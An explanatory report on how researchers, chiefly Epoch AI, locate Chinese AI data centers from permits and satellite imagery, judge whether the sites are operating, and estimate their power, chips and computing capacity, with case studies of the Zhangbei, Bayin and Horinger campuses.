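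Developers also register their projects with a local authority, which gives each one a code. Envision, a green technology company, is building a large AI campus in Ulanqab under the code 2501-150982-89-04-953605, which starts with the year and month of registration, January 2025. An environmental report on the campus's 220-kilovolt substation, completed in December 2025, gives the code and the name of the office that registered the project. It also gives the coordinates of the substation, which is inside the campus, so the site can be located without a search. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) covered Envision's August announcement that the campus was finished, and gave the city and a floor area of 120,000 square meters.

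Environmental documents are probably the best Chinese source for locations, because high-voltage substations and power lines need an assessment. The Datong ecology bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025) approved the power supply for the second phase of a computing center called Volcano Cloud Taihang. The name suggests that the center belongs to ByteDance, whose cloud business is called Volcano Engine. The approval covers an indoor substation with three 150-megavolt-ampere transformers, one of them a spare, so the substation could carry at most about 300 MW. It also covers two power lines, one 10.4 km long with 28 towers and the other 35.3 km long with 100 towers, and names the existing substation at the far end of each. An analyst who can find either substation can follow the towers to the data center.

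Energy-conservation reviews should be the best source on electricity use, but no published review of a large AI campus has turned up. Under Inner Mongolia's 2025 rules, a company can't start building until officials have reviewed the project's energy consumption and efficiency, and a finished building that skipped the review can't go into operation. The rules also cover conversions and expansions, which are hard to spot from above.

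Local governments also publish notices at later stages. On May 29, 2026, officials in Shanghai's Lingang area gave China Mobile a planning permit for a new equipment platform at its data center. The permit lists the street address and a floor area of 3,996 square meters. In September, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced that Building 2 on Huawei's Horinger campus had finished its "completion acceptance filing", a formal step before a building opens.

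Policy documents can also narrow a search. Inner Mongolia's guidance on computing directs new data centers with at least 3,000 standard racks (about 7.5 MW) to the Horinger cluster and denies policy support to those built elsewhere.

Stock-exchange filings are more useful for tracing ownership and finances than for finding locations. HEC, an industrial group that has been taking over Chindata's business in China, had an audit report prepared in June 2026 on the company it set up for the purchase. The report includes 96 pages of notes, which normally list major construction projects and the money spent on them. Those figures can show whether a project is progressing.

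A procurement tender would ideally give the type and number of chips, but no tender for a large AI campus has turned up. The nearest substitute is an official statement about planned purchases. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* draws on Bloomberg's reading of such statements and reports that one center was meant to have 80,500 of the chips. Because the chips are under American export controls, these plans are poor evidence of what is inside the buildings.

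Researchers have better documents for data centers in the United States. Diesel generators pollute the air when they run, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Applications often also include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. The Datong approval is a rough Chinese equivalent, with transformers in place of generators. Power estimates based on either kind of equipment can be wrong, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than their peak load, and a developer may choose transformers with later expansion in mind.

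### Recognizing an AI site from above

Epoch AI looks outside a building for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Other large buildings may have one or two of these, but the combination is unusual.

The cooling equipment stands beside the building or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large round fans, and air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small ones. A warehouse can have the same size and flat white roof as a data hall, but it has little cooling equipment, and there are trucks and loading areas along its edges. Generators are long, narrow boxes without fans on top, in evenly spaced rows beside the hall. They help rule out factories, which may have large cooling towers but seldom have enough backup power to keep everything running. The substation shows that the site can draw far more electricity than a warehouse or office park.

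An American substation is usually an open gray yard of metal frames and transformers. Chinese operators often put the same equipment inside a plain rectangular building, like the one in Datong. From above, the building could be mistaken for a storage shed if there were no power lines leading to it, and those lines aren't visible when they run underground. A visible substation might also supply neighboring sites, which is a common problem in industrial parks.

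Ordinary data centers also have all three signs, but AI data centers have more cooling for the size of the building. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones, and Epoch AI found enough cooling for AI in the West and South zones but not in the North Zone. Without checking the cooling, a researcher might have counted every building on the campus as AI capacity.

A site's architecture is a poor guide to whether it is a data center. Huawei's largest data center, in Gui'an, looks like a small European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

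### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building may still be empty, so researchers look for signs that its machines are working. The table lists the main signs, with examples from Epoch AI's pages on Horinger, VNET's Bayin campus and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finished roof, no cranes or building work | Horinger Building 4, May 2026 | The hall may be waiting for power, chips or customers |
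| Colored edges on cooling fans | Horinger Building 1, June 2025 | Fans also turn during tests |
| Water vapor above cooling towers | Horinger Building 1, March 2026 | Vapor is easy to see only in cool or damp air, and dry chillers produce none |
| Snow in some fan openings but not others | Zhangbei Buildings 4 and 5, December 2025 | Idle units may be spares, or unnecessary in cold weather |
| Parked cars | Horinger Building 4, May 2026 | They may belong to builders or office staff |
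| Three months since completion | VNET Building 1, July 2025 | Fit-out can take much longer |

The colored edges appear because a satellite's camera records red, green and blue light at slightly different moments and then combines them. A parked truck looks the same in all three, but a turning fan blade moves between them and leaves colored smears. These smears are good evidence that the fan was on at that moment. Their absence is weaker evidence that the data center was idle, since an operator may switch off many fans on a cold day.

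Snow on a chiller suggests that it is idle, because warm air from a working chiller would melt the snow. In an image from December 23, 2025, Epoch AI saw snow in some of the fan openings on Zhangbei's Buildings 4 and 5, and concluded that those chillers were off and the others probably on. It did not yet count the two buildings, or Building 6 next to them, as operational, but it assumed that all three had started by January 3, 2026, 11 days after the image. About half of the campus's estimated 169 MW of IT power depends on that assumption, and Epoch AI's page lists no later high-resolution image to test it.

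Turning fans, vapor and melted snow all show that a building is giving off heat, but the heat may not come from AI chips. Contractors often test a new hall with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers. A single image taken during such a test could make an empty hall look as if it were in use. Repeated signs of heat over several months are much more convincing. Building 1 in Horinger had turning fans in June 2025 and vapor in March 2026, so it was very probably in regular use.

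The Federation of American Scientists doesn't consider parked vehicles a significant sign of activity, because they show only that staff are probably on site. Epoch AI uses them alongside other evidence. In March 2026, Horinger's Building 4 had a crane over it and cooling towers with no visible vapor. By May, the building was complete, some of its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Epoch AI then counted it as operational.

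The three-month fit-out is the weakest of these signs because it is assumed rather than observed. The estimated start dates for VNET's campus depend heavily on it. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 was structurally complete in April 2025 and started operating in July, followed by Buildings 2 and 5 in November and Building 4 in December. These four buildings account for all 221 MW of the campus's estimated IT power. On its page about the campus, Epoch AI does not mention turning fans or water vapor at any of them.

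Three months is plausible if the owner has the chips and a customer ready. But across Ulanqab, more than a third of the racks built by October 2026 were not in operation, and Chinese companies have struggled to get enough AI chips, so VNET's halls could have been partly empty for longer than Epoch AI assumes. In Horinger, Epoch AI allows for empty racks by multiplying building capacity by the area's reported rack occupancy rate, about 76%.

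The result also depends on when the three months begin. Epoch AI judged Building 2 in Horinger structurally complete in an image from June 7, 2026, though some construction equipment remained. Three months from that date would put its start in early September. Epoch AI instead counts from the local government's acceptance notice of around September 23, which gives a start date of December 22.

A building can also be finished before it has electricity. Microsoft completed one in San Antonio before its on-site substation was ready, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's dated observations. Epoch AI therefore dates the start of operations to July 2024, when it thinks the substation was ready.

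Even good images usually give a range of dates. Building 5 in Horinger was still unfinished on May 12, 2026, and its fans were turning on August 18, so it could have started operating at any time in those three months. Epoch AI's timeline uses the August date, so the computing in buildings dated this way may have been available somewhat earlier than the database shows.

### Thermal images and night lights

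Heat would be a more direct sign of operation than parked cars or an assumed fit-out. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones, but flying a drone near a data center is harder in China than in Texas. Satellites can take thermal images without that problem, but the free images have pixels roughly 100 meters wide, too coarse to distinguish a hall from its neighbors in a cluster. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, can reach a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful heat signs from buildings, but leaves testing this to future research.

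Night lights look less promising because the standard satellite images of them have pixels at least about 500 meters across, and a data hall's lighting has little to do with its computing. A brightly lit construction site could look busier than the finished building.

No published study appears to give an accuracy rate for either method at Chinese AI data centers. Automated detection from ordinary images is still mostly an idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists, partly because a model would need many labeled examples and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Academic work has concentrated instead on carbon emissions. Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Gigabytes to Gigatons*, studied these emissions by compiling an inventory of Chinese data centers by location and combining it with data on the electricity network.

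### What these methods miss

Small sites are the largest gap, and they matter a lot in China's coastal cities. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch generally includes data centers that will have about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Six 30 MW sites would together have more IT power than Huawei's Horinger campus had in August 2026, yet each could occupy an ordinary-looking city building.

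Official lists can help identify some sites. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, that threshold is only 2 MW. The lists include company and building names, but a listed building doesn't necessarily hold AI chips.

Refitted buildings are also easy to miss because there is no cleared land or new roof. At Alibaba's long-established site in Zhangbei, the visible change at the buildings Epoch AI tracks was new chillers. Workers started installing them on Buildings 1 to 3 in July 2024, according to the data Globaia copied in September 2026. An earlier version of Epoch AI's page dated the start of construction to May 2024, with groundwork around the buildings. Sentinel-2 images would show little of such a refit, so a researcher needs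 a reason to buy sharper images of an old site.

For now, a lack of visible fans isn't enough to rule out a site, because some buildings have cooling equipment that can't be seen from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but such a building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Water-cooled chillers are also usually indoors, though their cooling towers may be visible. Epoch AI expects hidden cooling to become less practical as racks use more power.

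The tenant is often unknown even when everything else is clear. Epoch AI marks ByteDance as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus. Shared buildings are even harder to assess. In Atlanta, Elon Musk's xAI has about 12,400 Nvidia chips in a building it shares with other tenants. The cooling equipment serves all of them, so Epoch AI relied on documents xAI had submitted to a local development authority. Without similar documents, an AI cluster in a shared Chinese building could go undetected.

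### How much Epoch AI's database covers

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It made this estimate by comparing the computing capacity of the sites in the database with a world total based on chip sales.

The database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and covered 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest version has 99 sites and raises its figure for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power, more than Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

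Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. There is no published count by country for the 99 sites. The database includes at least Zhangbei, Bayin and Horinger, and possibly Huawei's campus in Wuhu, since Epoch AI has also estimated how long a building there took to construct.

Coverage of China is therefore probably far below 46%. Epoch AI estimates that the three campuses had a combined 174,000 H100e in March 2026. The official national total of 1,880 EFLOPS for the end of that month equals about 1.9 million H100e. If that total is right, the three campuses had about 9% of it.

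## Estimating power and computing capacity from images

Satellite images show the equipment that removes heat from a data center's chips, and the size of that equipment indicates how much power the servers can draw. The images don't show the chips themselves, so estimating computing capacity also requires assuming which chips the building holds. In China, a wrong assumption about the chips can easily affect the computing estimate more than an error in the power estimate does.

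### From fans to megawatts

An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units, counts the fans on each unit and measures how wide the fans are. Epoch AI converts these measurements into cooling capacity with statistical models, which it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers, the model uses the number of fans per unit. Cooling towers need a separate model. Two formulas then give the power:

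IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. The total cooling capacity is therefore higher than the IT power but lower than the facility power, which also includes the electricity that runs the cooling.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. If the peak PUE is 1.2, the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2, so the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

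Epoch AI uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. The higher default is close to the average annual PUE of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute reports for data centers of at least 30 MW. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, though its peak PUE is probably higher. Peak PUE also tends to be higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling.

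Neither default comes from Chinese data. New data centers in China's western hubs must keep their annual PUE below 1.2, so a peak of 1.4 may be too high for some of them. The choice of peak PUE affects IT power estimates that start from a substation, but not those that start from the cooling equipment, where peak PUE is only applied afterwards. The substation that officials approved for the Volcano Cloud Taihang center in Datong can carry about 300 MW, which would support 250 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 but only 214 MW at 1.4.

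### Why the type of cooling comes first

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make a power estimate far too high. Epoch AI applied the model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

Cooling towers and air-cooled units both look like rows of fans from above, but a fan on a cooling tower removes much more heat than a fan of the same size on an air-cooled unit. A cooling tower evaporates water, and each liter that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules. An air-cooled unit relies on air alone, and a cubic meter of air that warms by 10 °C carries away only about 12 kilojoules.

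The number and size of the fans help distinguish chillers from cooling towers. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each, while the towers in Omaha have two. The water vapor above Huawei's Horinger campus is good evidence of evaporative cooling. Epoch AI describes the new equipment at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus as chillers but lists the cooling type as unknown.

Even when the type of cooling equipment is identified correctly, the amount of heat it can remove depends on conditions. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Climate probably matters too. An air-cooled chiller can usually remove more heat in cooler air, so a model could underestimate capacity at sites in places like Ulanqab, where summers are mild.

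Cooling capacity can also exceed what the AI chips need. Operators install spare units and may install cooling long before they buy all the servers. In Melbourne, the developer Firmus had 53 chillers with 20 fans each by May 2026, according to data Globaia copied from Epoch AI. That was more than enough for the 18,400 Nvidia chips Firmus had announced, so Epoch AI counted only those chips.

A site may also run ordinary servers, and their heat looks the same from above. At Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI attributes only about 44% of the IT power to advanced AI chips, based on the types of servers that Amazon rents out there. An older cloud site in China could need a similar correction, but an outsider may not have a list of its servers.

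### How accurate the power estimates are

Google's Omaha building is also the best published check on the cooling model. A permit document lists the capacity of its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, that equals 211.7 MW. The model's estimate of 210.5 MW is less than 1% lower. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and calls its estimates near-perfect in both.

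This checks only the cooling capacity, and the IT power is less certain. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with a reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on the number of chips. The results were between 77 and 118% of the reference. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data after initially finding larger errors.

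A better guide for a new site is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the true figure would then be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI has six sources on power, including direct reports and estimates based on cooling and chips. These range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, it estimates 340 MW of IT power and 230,000 chips. That is reasonably close to the figures Anthropic gave when it agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, which were more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips.

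None of the checks described in Epoch AI's methodology is in China. The separate satellite study by the Federation of American Scientists is not a fully independent test, because it draws on Epoch AI's project and its author contributed to that project. The closest available check in China is Huawei's Horinger campus, where reported card capacities give a second way to estimate the hardware. But the reports give the number of chips the buildings can hold, not the number Huawei has installed. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best read as a minimum uncertainty for Chinese sites.

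### From megawatts to chips

If an analyst knows what kind of chip a building uses, the next formula gives the number:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one chip, roughly the most it can draw continuously. Server overhead is the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. It accounts for the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches and storage.

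Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72 rack. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other manufacturers' chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, also based on the GB200 rack. An older method, in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, multiplied chip power by 1.82 to cover the other hardware. Some Chinese chips have no public power rating, according to the same page.

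If a company discloses how many chips a site has, the formula can also be reversed to calculate the site's IT power, by multiplying the number of chips by the power per chip and the overheads. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the cooling model, but companies rarely disclose enough information to use it.

The last step converts the chips to H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

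The divisor is the H100's dense rate, half the 3.958 × 10^15 that Nvidia advertises. It is easy to forget to halve such figures and so double the estimate of a site's computing capacity.

### Guessing which chips are inside

Most operators don't disclose their chips, so Epoch AI infers the chip type from a data center's owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company bought in each quarter and assumes that a chip enters use about one quarter after its sale. For example, a Google data center that opened in early 2026 probably has a mix of Google's own TPU v6e and v7 chips, and a Microsoft one that opened by mid-2025 probably has Nvidia B200s.

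Cooling equipment can also help identify the chips. One of the Abilene buildings has the same design as earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. According to the notes in Epoch AI's database, this suggests the same number of servers, each drawing slightly more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300. The database labels every chip type and quantity as either a company disclosure or an estimate, so readers can see how much of a site's total depends on estimates.

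The same approach works less well in China. The ownership data put all mainland buyers in one "China" category, with smuggled chips counted separately, so they don't show what Alibaba or ByteDance bought in a given quarter. The owner may also be uncertain, as it is at VNET's campus in Ulanqab.

A hall's opening date still helps identify its chips, because export rules and Huawei's production have changed which ones buyers could get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 for China, until October 2023. The H20 followed from February 2024 to April 2025. Huawei mainly made the Ascend 910B in 2024 and the 910C in 2025. A hall that opened in late 2024 is therefore more likely to have H20s than 910Cs, and the reverse is true of one that opened at the end of 2025.

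But different chips were available at the same time. In 2024, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, and smugglers probably supplied tens of thousands more, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Huawei was making hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Companies that expected export bans also had good reason to stockpile chips. The estimate for Zhangbei doesn't follow the one-quarter rule, since it assumes H20s in buildings that opened in January 2026, about nine months after the main period of sales ended.

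A state-funded project is more likely to have domestic chips, but a private company could have bought either domestic or foreign ones. Although chips also vary among American sites, an analyst usually knows who owns the site, and Google and Amazon mostly install chips they designed themselves.

### One 100 MW building with two kinds of chip

Suppose a satellite image shows a hall with four cooling towers like those in Omaha, each with two 5.5-meter fans. At 30 MW per tower, the towers can remove 120 MW of heat. Dividing by an assumed cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 100 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 140 MW.

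The calculation for the H20 uses the rated power and throughput from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The chip count for Zhangbei in Globaia's data implies 793 watts of IT power per H20. Dividing that by the IT overhead of 1.14 and the chip's rated power gives a server overhead of 1.74.

The 910C's capacity is harder to estimate because Huawei hasn't published the chip's 8-bit throughput, which Epoch AI assumes is between 1,500 and 1,600 × 10^12 operations per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which covers running DeepSeek's R1 model on Huawei's 384-chip machine, reports that each chip processed 5,655 tokens of prompts per second, or 3.76 tokens per second for every 10^12 operations per second of capacity. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,504 × 10^12, slightly below the 1,560 × 10^12 that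 comes from doubling the chip's 16-bit rate.

| Step | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of the building | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Rated chip power | 400 W | about 800 W |
| Server and IT overhead | 1.74 × 1.14 = 1.98 | 1.74 for both |
| IT power per chip | 793 W | 1,392 W |
| Number of chips | 126,000 | 71,800 |
| 8-bit operations per second per chip | 296 × 10^12 | 1,504 × 10^12 |
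| Total operations per second | 3.73 × 10^19 | 1.08 × 10^20 |
| Computing capacity | 18,800 H100e | 54,600 H100e |

The same building has 2.9 times as much computing capacity with 910Cs as with H20s, even though it holds far fewer chips.

The overheads add some uncertainty. Using the combined factor of 1.74 for the H20 as well would raise its total by 14%, to about 21,500 H100e. For the 910C, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 559 kilowatts for the whole 384-chip system, or 1,456 watts per chip, which would lower the total to about 52,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures for VNET's campus imply 1,370 watts per chip, which would instead raise the 910C total slightly.

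The uncertainty in the power estimate is larger. If the true IT power is anywhere from 71 to 140 MW, the building holds 13,500 to 26,400 H100e if it uses H20s, or 39,000 to 76,400 if it uses 910Cs. For an analyst who doesn't know the chip type, the range is therefore 13,500 to 76,400, almost a factor of six. Knowing the chip type would narrow this to a factor of two, while knowing only the exact power would narrow it to a factor of about three.

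These totals also assume that every rack is full. At the 76% occupancy that Epoch AI uses for Horinger, the 910C building would have about 41,500 H100e.

The simpler rule in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, which doubles the chips' rated power, gives higher chip counts. For 100 MW of facility power, it gives 125,000 H20s, while the detailed method gives about 90,000 if the peak PUE is 1.4, because only 71 MW reaches the IT equipment.

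### What peak throughput leaves out

Memory is the biggest omission for the H20. When a model generates text, its chips repeatedly read huge amounts of data from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Memory speed is therefore usually the bottleneck in inference, while arithmetic speed usually is in training, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

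An H20 can move 4.0 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100 and 3.2 for the 910C. If the hypothetical building were filled with H20s, they could move about 504,000 terabytes per second, as much as 150,000 H100s. If it were filled with 910Cs, they could move about 230,000, as much as 69,000 H100s. So although the H20 building is much worse for training, it could be better for answering users' questions.

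The number format also matters. Most developers of leading models train with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which the H100 handles directly. The 910C doesn't, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains. DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit integers (INT8) to run them on 910Cs. This seems to work well for inference. The *CloudMatrix384* paper found that the converted R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek's own version on 16 benchmarks.

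For training, a developer would probably have to use 16-bit numbers on a 910C, which would halve its speed. Compared with an H100 training in FP8, each 910C would then be worth about 0.38 H100e instead of 0.76, and the whole building would be worth about 27,000 H100e. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8, so its disadvantage in training is smaller than its lower rating suggests.

Software can raise or lower the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to perform 60% as well as an H100, below the 76% that its peak rating implies. In the tests on Huawei's machine, each 910C had about 90% of an H100's output, both in processing prompts and in generating text. But Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow had optimized the software for this work, and the H100 figures came from other developers' tests under slightly different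 conditions. A typical Chinese customer probably gets less out of the chips than Huawei does.

The same chips at the same power can also differ in output by a factor of 3.6, depending on how fast users want their answers. When the system had 50 milliseconds to produce each user's next token, a 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second across all its users. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it generated only 538 because it could serve far fewer users at once.

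H100e also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data from each other. A 910C can send 2,800 gigabits per second to other chips in its 384-chip machine, but only 400 to chips in other machines, according to Tom's Hardware. The drop is even steeper in Nvidia's systems. Large training runs span many machines, so their speed depends on how well the developer limits traffic between them.

Chips also break, and each failure can force a training run to go back to its last saved copy. If each chip failed on average once every 50,000 hours (almost six years), a run on all 71,800 chips in the building would have a failure about every 42 minutes. IFP considers Huawei's chips less reliable than American ones and says their software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. It doesn't give a failure rate, so there is no good way to adjust H100e for reliability.

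### Estimating what a site costs

Epoch AI estimates capital cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. That rate includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling equipment. The hypothetical building would cost $3.8 billion by this method, whether it held H20s or 910Cs. Epoch AI uses one rate for all sites because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. It acknowledges that real costs vary a lot with the hardware, the buyer's discounts and local wages.

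The $2.6 billion for servers and networks seems plausible for the H20. The chip sold for about $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 126,000 of them would cost $1.3 to $1.9 billion. One 2023 estimate put the rest of an H100 server at about $10,000 per chip. If the rest of an H20 server costs about the same, the total comes to $2.5 to $3.2 billion.

Prices for the 910C are less certain. IFP's comparison implies that a 910C costs about 12% less than an H200, or roughly $19,000 to $26,000 at 2025 prices. At that price, the chips would cost $1.4 to $1.9 billion, leaving $0.7 to $1.2 billion for servers and networks.

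The construction part is more likely to be too high for China, where labor and much of the equipment are cheaper. Zhongjin Data's planned computing park in Huailai would cost 8 billion yuan for 360 MW of IT power, or about $3.3 million per megawatt. That is too little to include AI servers, so it probably covers only construction, which costs $12 million per megawatt in the model. At Huailai's rate, the hypothetical building would cost about $2.9 billion including hardware, almost a quarter less than the model's estimate. But the Huailai figure comes from a signing ceremony, and the real cost could be higher.

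The model can also overestimate the cost of refitted sites. Alibaba put new chillers on existing buildings in Zhangbei, but the model applies the full rate to the campus, which includes land and new buildings. The model could underestimate the cost of a site that depends on the black market, because smuggled chips can cost much more than legal ones.

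## Three Chinese campuses measured: Zhangbei, Bayin and Horinger

Epoch AI has applied these methods to three large campuses in northern China and published estimates for their individual buildings. Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei and Huawei's in Horinger have almost the same estimated IT power, but Huawei's has two and a half times as much computing capacity. Nearly all of that difference comes from the chips Epoch AI assumes each company uses.

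| Campus | Date of estimate | Operational IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW | Assumed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | July 14, 2026 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | October 30, 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 | Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger | November 6, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 | Ascend 910C, some 910B |

All three campuses have less computing per megawatt than sites with Nvidia's unrestricted chips. Epoch AI data that Globaia copied in September 2026 work out to about 690 H100e per megawatt at a Meta site in Oregon with H100s, and about 1,200 at a Norwegian site with the newer B200.

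### Alibaba Zhangbei

Epoch AI counts Zhangbei's Buildings 1 to 3 as operational from September 17, 2025, with 85 MW of IT power and about 16,000 H100e. An image from that day shows new chillers on all three buildings and transmission lines running to a large substation. The buildings therefore seemed to have the power and cooling they needed, but the image doesn't show whether they were running.

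Buildings 4 to 6, which Epoch AI assumes started in January 2026, account for the other 84 MW and 16,000 H100e. The evidence is weakest for Building 6. The December 2025 image showed snow on the neighboring buildings' chillers, but Building 6 still had construction equipment around it. By December 2026, the estimate for the whole campus depended on images almost a year old.

Epoch AI is confident that Alibaba owns the chips and considers it the likely user. The estimate assumes the chips are Nvidia H20s and works out to 213,211 of them. That is about a fifth of the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers legally received in 2024, so Alibaba could plausibly have bought that many. But the H20 does so little computation per watt that assuming almost any other chip would raise the estimate of total computing power.

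| Chips at Zhangbei | H100e per MW | Campus total |
|---|---|---|
| H20 in all six buildings | 189 | 32,000 H100e |
| H20 in Buildings 1–3, Ascend 910C in Buildings 4–6 | 340–370 | 57,000–63,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C in all six buildings | 485–557 | 82,000–94,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H800 in all six buildings | 688 | 116,000 H100e |

The 910C rows use the ratios that Epoch AI's figures imply for Horinger and Bayin. The H800 row uses the ratio for Meta's site in Oregon, because the H800 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100.

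If the campus doesn't use H20s throughout, the mixed case is probably the most likely alternative, since Buildings 4 to 6 opened well after the main period of H20 sales. The mixed case would roughly double the campus's computing capacity. A campus full of H800s is much less likely, because Nvidia stopped selling them to China nine months before Alibaba began installing the new chillers.

The total could also be lower than 32,000 H100e, because Zhangbei is an old cloud site and some of the refitted halls may still run ordinary servers. If AI chips used only 44% of the IT power, as Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Zhangbei would have about 14,000 H100e even if every AI server used H20s.

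### VNET Bayin

Bayin has the largest estimate of the three and the weakest evidence about who uses it. According to Epoch AI, VNET, the landlord, has said the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests. ByteDance is identified only as a "speculative" owner and user of the chips.

| Building | Structurally complete | Counted as operational from | IT power | Computing capacity |
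|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 1, 2025 | 38 MW | 21,000 H100e |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 1, 2025 | 133 MW | 73,000 H100e |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 1, 2025 | 50 MW | 29,000 H100e |

All these start dates depend on the assumed three-month fit-out. Epoch AI also describes the four buildings as operational in an image from March 2026, without saying what in the image indicates this. It doesn't explain why it counts Building 4 but not Building 3, although workers were putting the final roofs on both in August 2025.

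The chips are also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes Bayin has 910Cs because of when its halls opened, but ByteDance, if it is the customer, could have brought H20s it had bought earlier. With H20s in every building, Bayin would have only about 42,000 H100e, and if Zhangbei had 910Cs, it would be much larger than Bayin.

Huawei's sales offer a rough check on the estimate for Bayin. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the campus would hold about 162,000 910Cs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's sales of the chip at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Bayin would have 18% of those, which is high but possible for a campus of this size.

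The timing is harder to explain. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips go into use about four months after they are sold. If so, Huawei must have sold all of Bayin's chips by about the end of July 2025, long before its sales reached 907,000, and the campus would have needed a much larger share of the chips available then. Either one customer got unusually good access to 910Cs, or the halls filled more slowly than Epoch AI estimates, or the halls also hold other chips.

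By August 2025 VNET had started nine buildings, and by March 2026 it was working on the foundations for Buildings 10 and 11. The latest high-resolution image Epoch AI lists, from May 2026, shows that Building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only its roof, so it could be operational by the end of the year. The 221 MW figure may already be out of date.

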